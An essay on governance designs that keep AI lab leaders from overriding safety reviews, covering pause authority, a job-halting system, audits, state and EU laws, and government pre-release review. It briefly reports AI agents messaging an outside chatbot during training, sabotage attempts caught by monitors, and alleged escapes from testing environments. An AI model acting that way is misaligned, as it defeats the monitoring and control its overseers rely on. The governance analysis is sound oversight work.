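Some important decisions don't involve a release, such as how much of its own research a lab hands over to AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes setting limits on the AI systems' authority in these decisions, subject to board approval, and increasing oversight as AI speeds up the research.

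### Reasons in writing

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This is useful because it can give staff something to check after the launch. For example, if an executive writes that the monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts, staff can check that number. But this requirement doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish the justification.

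A stricter rule would make leaders publish their reasons, under their own names and with the reviewers' original recommendation attached, whenever they rejected advice, shortened a test or declared a model exempt. The rule needs to cover exemptions, because otherwise leaders would declare models exempt to avoid explaining themselves. A lab could withhold details that would help attackers, but someone outside management should decide which ones.

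Reviewers should also finish their recommendation before the chief executive reveals a preference. Otherwise they may hold back, as one FDA reviewer did over eteplirsen. Published reasons would make an override embarrassing but still possible, as they do at the FDA.

### Who can press pause?

OpenAI gave some staff a kind of pause authority in August 2026. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

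The August rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, on-call staff looked at a puzzling alert and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rule, they would have to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. But the company did not specify who may lift a pause, and the rule would not bind executives if they could cancel a pause soon after it began.

In the incident behind OpenAI's second training pause, in September, monitors detected the agent's messages to an outside chatbot within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

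The August rule covers training and testing. For releases, a lab could let any evaluator pause a launch for 48 hours and allow only the release committee to end the pause early. The pause should expire automatically, because otherwise any evaluator could block a launch indefinitely. Two days is long enough for the committee to hear from the evaluator who objected.

### What OpenAI reported in November 2026

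OpenAI now requires stronger evidence in its safety review each time it expands a model's use, and it acknowledged that this slows its releases, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "may" check the decision at each stage, according to 日本時事新聞. Leadership can still approve a deployment over the SAG's objections unless the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or the full board intervenes.

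OpenAI wants to require safety documentation before frontier training continues, but the requirement is not yet firm. In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Until a rule names someone who can reject a safety case, leaders can waive this step by deciding that the documentation is good enough.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the most concrete of the new measures, a system for halting research jobs. To stop a job, monitors or staff send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the system checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system stores permissions for a short time.

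If OpenAI's Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it, all the affected jobs lose access to their models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). An executive therefore couldn't keep a job running by disabling the system. But the system only carries out decisions, so it can't make a reluctant manager order a halt or prevent someone with enough authority from ordering a restart. It also covers research jobs, while the company's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

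Under one OpenAI procedure, any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident, and the SAG, rather than executives, settles disagreements. The SAG's members might hesitate to embarrass the leaders who appoint them, but a single manager can't suppress the proposal.

### Auditors who report to the board

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it is checking. Banks and listed companies normally have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI lab could set one up.

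The auditors could examine a lab at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether dangerous-capability tests are valid and safeguards are reliable. At the system level, they would examine access controls, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they would examine release gates, the routes for raising concerns, and the controls on overrides.

Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mainly on documents and interviews, but they can be misleading. The credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents, yet attackers got in through known software flaws that it had failed to patch. Gomez and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine technical evidence too. To audit a release gate, auditors could use timestamps to compare when the last test finished, when the committee approved the model, and when engineers switched it on.

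Auditors employed by the lab know the company and can examine its secrets without taking them elsewhere, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the lab and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. People who join from a safety team should wait before auditing controls they helped design. Only the board should be able to dismiss the chief audit executive, so that the chief executive can't do so in response to a critical report.

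To find out whether a lab follows its written procedures, auditors need more than those procedures and the organisation chart. They also need what Gomez and colleagues call operational information, such as interviews and incident records. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Technical information, such as logs and the model itself, is the most dangerous to share. A lab can limit that risk by giving auditors brief, supervised access, as OpenAI did when Apollo Research examined the private reasoning of two of its models. If a lab refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check.

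Internal audit is too slow to stop a particular launch. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. Gomez and colleagues also propose rapid reviews, for example after a lab deploys a model without the required sign-off, but even these take six to eight weeks. The main benefit of internal audit is deterrence, because an executive who expects the board to learn of an override and object to it may decide against it.

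### Auditors from outside

An outside auditor doesn't work for the chief executive. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues, would have outside auditors examine a lab's safety decisions as well as its models. They would see governance records and interview staff. They would judge the lab against regulations and industry best practice, so leaders couldn't get a good result just by weakening their own rules.

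The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading labs, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. For now, an audit is more likely to catch leaders who are careless about safety processes than leaders who hide an override.

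An audit's conclusions would also lapse when their conditions no longer held, so a lab couldn't use an audit from March to defend a model it had substantially changed in June.

OpenAI has adopted a few of these ideas voluntarily. It says the protocols for its pilot with outside assessors include cooling-off periods and talking to employees. Legislation would matter more than a voluntary pilot, and in 2026 OpenAI announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

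### Laws that enforce a lab's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine of up to $1 million. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers as well.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of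 large frontier developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028.

The EU AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Companies can comply with the act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires them to make their board or a similar body responsible for checking that risk management works. Gomez and colleagues suggest using internal audit for this. But the act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover the earlier gates.

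A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 hours, so an American fine of that size is unlikely to change its decision to launch a model. For a company with €50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be €1.5 billion, and losing access to the European market could cost even more.

A more basic weakness of the American laws is that they mostly enforce what a lab has chosen to write. If the framework lets the chief executive reject the reviewers' advice, doing so breaks no promise. Leaders can also weaken the framework, publish the change, and comply with the weaker version. The laws would be much more useful if a lab wrote a one-way veto into its framework, because releasing a model without the committee's approval would then be a violation. But the prospect of fines gives labs a reason to promise less.

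States can also go to court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped testing environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reported. The case is unresolved. If the court grants the order, OpenAI's leaders could not waive it as they could a company policy.

### A government gate that politicians can open or close

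The federal government could also review models before release. In May 2026, President Trump scrapped an order for voluntary reviews on the day he was due to sign it, saying he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of" America's lead over China, according to CIO Dive.

He changed course within weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

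The government has therefore shown that it can stop a lab's leaders, which few of the other designs have done. But without published criteria, officials could override the approval process in either direction, approving a dangerous model because of competition with China or blocking a safe one because its maker had annoyed the White House. Lab staff who objected to a release could not rely on this process, since its outcome would depend on the politics at the time.

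### Three days to launch

Suppose an AI lab's chief executive decides on a Monday to release a new AI agent on Thursday, because a rival will probably launch the following week. An evaluation of whether the agent can break into a well-defended company network needs nine more days to finish.

At a lab where safety review is only advisory, the safety group discusses the problem on Tuesday. Most members want to wait, but they write that the model "would benefit from further testing". The chief executive reads a summary on Wednesday, accepts the remaining risk and approves the launch, and the agent goes on sale on Thursday.

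The test finishes six days after that. If the agent fails, the lab can withdraw it, but criminals may already have used it. The chief executive has followed the framework, so regulators may have no violation to punish, and the public may never learn that a test was missing.

In another version of this example, the same lab has the strongest combination of designs. The testing team sends its results and a list of what is unfinished directly to the release committee. The chief executive argues that the agent is only an update to an older model, but the committee, which decides which models it covers, disagrees. On Tuesday the chief executive proposes making the network test optional. The lab publishes the proposal, and the change can apply only to the next model.

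On Wednesday an evaluator sees that engineers still have the launch scheduled for Thursday, and pauses it for 48 hours. The committee meets that afternoon and refuses a full release, but allows a trial with 200 vetted customers and the agent's network tools switched off. The chief executive can accept the trial or wait. If the agent passes its test the following Wednesday, the committee can approve it for launch on Thursday, a week late.

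The chief executive could still get around this combination of safeguards. Before the committee heard anything, he could have told the testing team to cut the nine remaining days to two, so that the test appeared on the list as finished. To prevent this, the lab would have to fix the length and content of each test before setting a launch date, and the auditors would have to compare that plan with the logs. The evaluator who paused the launch also needs protection, because none of these safeguards stops a manager from later denying her a promotion.

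### Are these designs worth the trouble?

The obvious drawback is delay. Suppose 20 evaluators can each call a 48-hour pause, and each does so needlessly on 2% of releases. If they act independently, about one release in three has at least one needless pause (1 − 0.98^20 = 33%). But even if the pauses never overlap, they delay each release by an average of only 0.8 days, which is small when major models come out about every 110 days. An overcautious committee could cause far longer delays, so it should have to state what evidence would change its mind, and the lab should start the slow tests early.

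A veto could also leave nobody accountable. If a committee holds back a model that would have helped defend hospitals from hackers, the chief executive can blame the committee, and its members can blame one another. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would help. The chief executive would still be responsible for every release, since he or she could refuse one the committee had approved.

Capture of the auditor is harder to prevent. A lab that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But it also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, so its solution is incomplete. Until there is a better solution, an audit should supplement a committee's veto rather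 than replace it.

OpenAI argues that a lab holding back alone can fall behind rivals that don't follow the same rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants labs to agree on limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, but it has not settled where the first limit should be. Without such an agreement, a lab's leaders can use a rival as a reason for an exception to its safety rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider such an exception even for a "critical risk" model.

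The objection is much stronger against a long pause than against the one-week delay in the example. Laws can also reduce the disadvantage, since the EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market. Those rules can't do much about a lab that stays out of that market or a government that wants its own companies to go faster.

### The designs against the six routes

In the table, a design blocks a route if leaders can't use that route without breaking a rule or getting the consent of someone they don't control. A design slows a route if it delays the override or makes it more likely to become known. The ratings are judgments and assume that people follow the design as written.

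| Design | Reject the advice | Declare the case exempt | Cut the time for review | Rewrite the rule | Replace the reviewers | Punish the objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way veto alone | Blocks | Open | Slows | Open | Open | Open |
| One-way veto with protected members, control over exemptions and no weaker rules mid-review | Blocks | Blocks | Slows | Blocks for the current model | Blocks | Open |
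| Published reasons for every override | Slows | Slows | Slows | Open | Open | Open |
| Temporary pause by staff | Slows | Slows | Slows | Open | Open | Open |
| Central system for halting jobs | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Slows | Slows | Slows | Open | Slows | Slows |
| Outside audit at level 2 | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
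| Laws enforcing the lab's framework | Slows, if the framework makes the advice binding | Slows | Slows, if the framework fixes the tests | Slows | Open | Slows |
| US government access before release | Slows, if officials choose | Open | Slows, if officials choose | Open | Open | Open |
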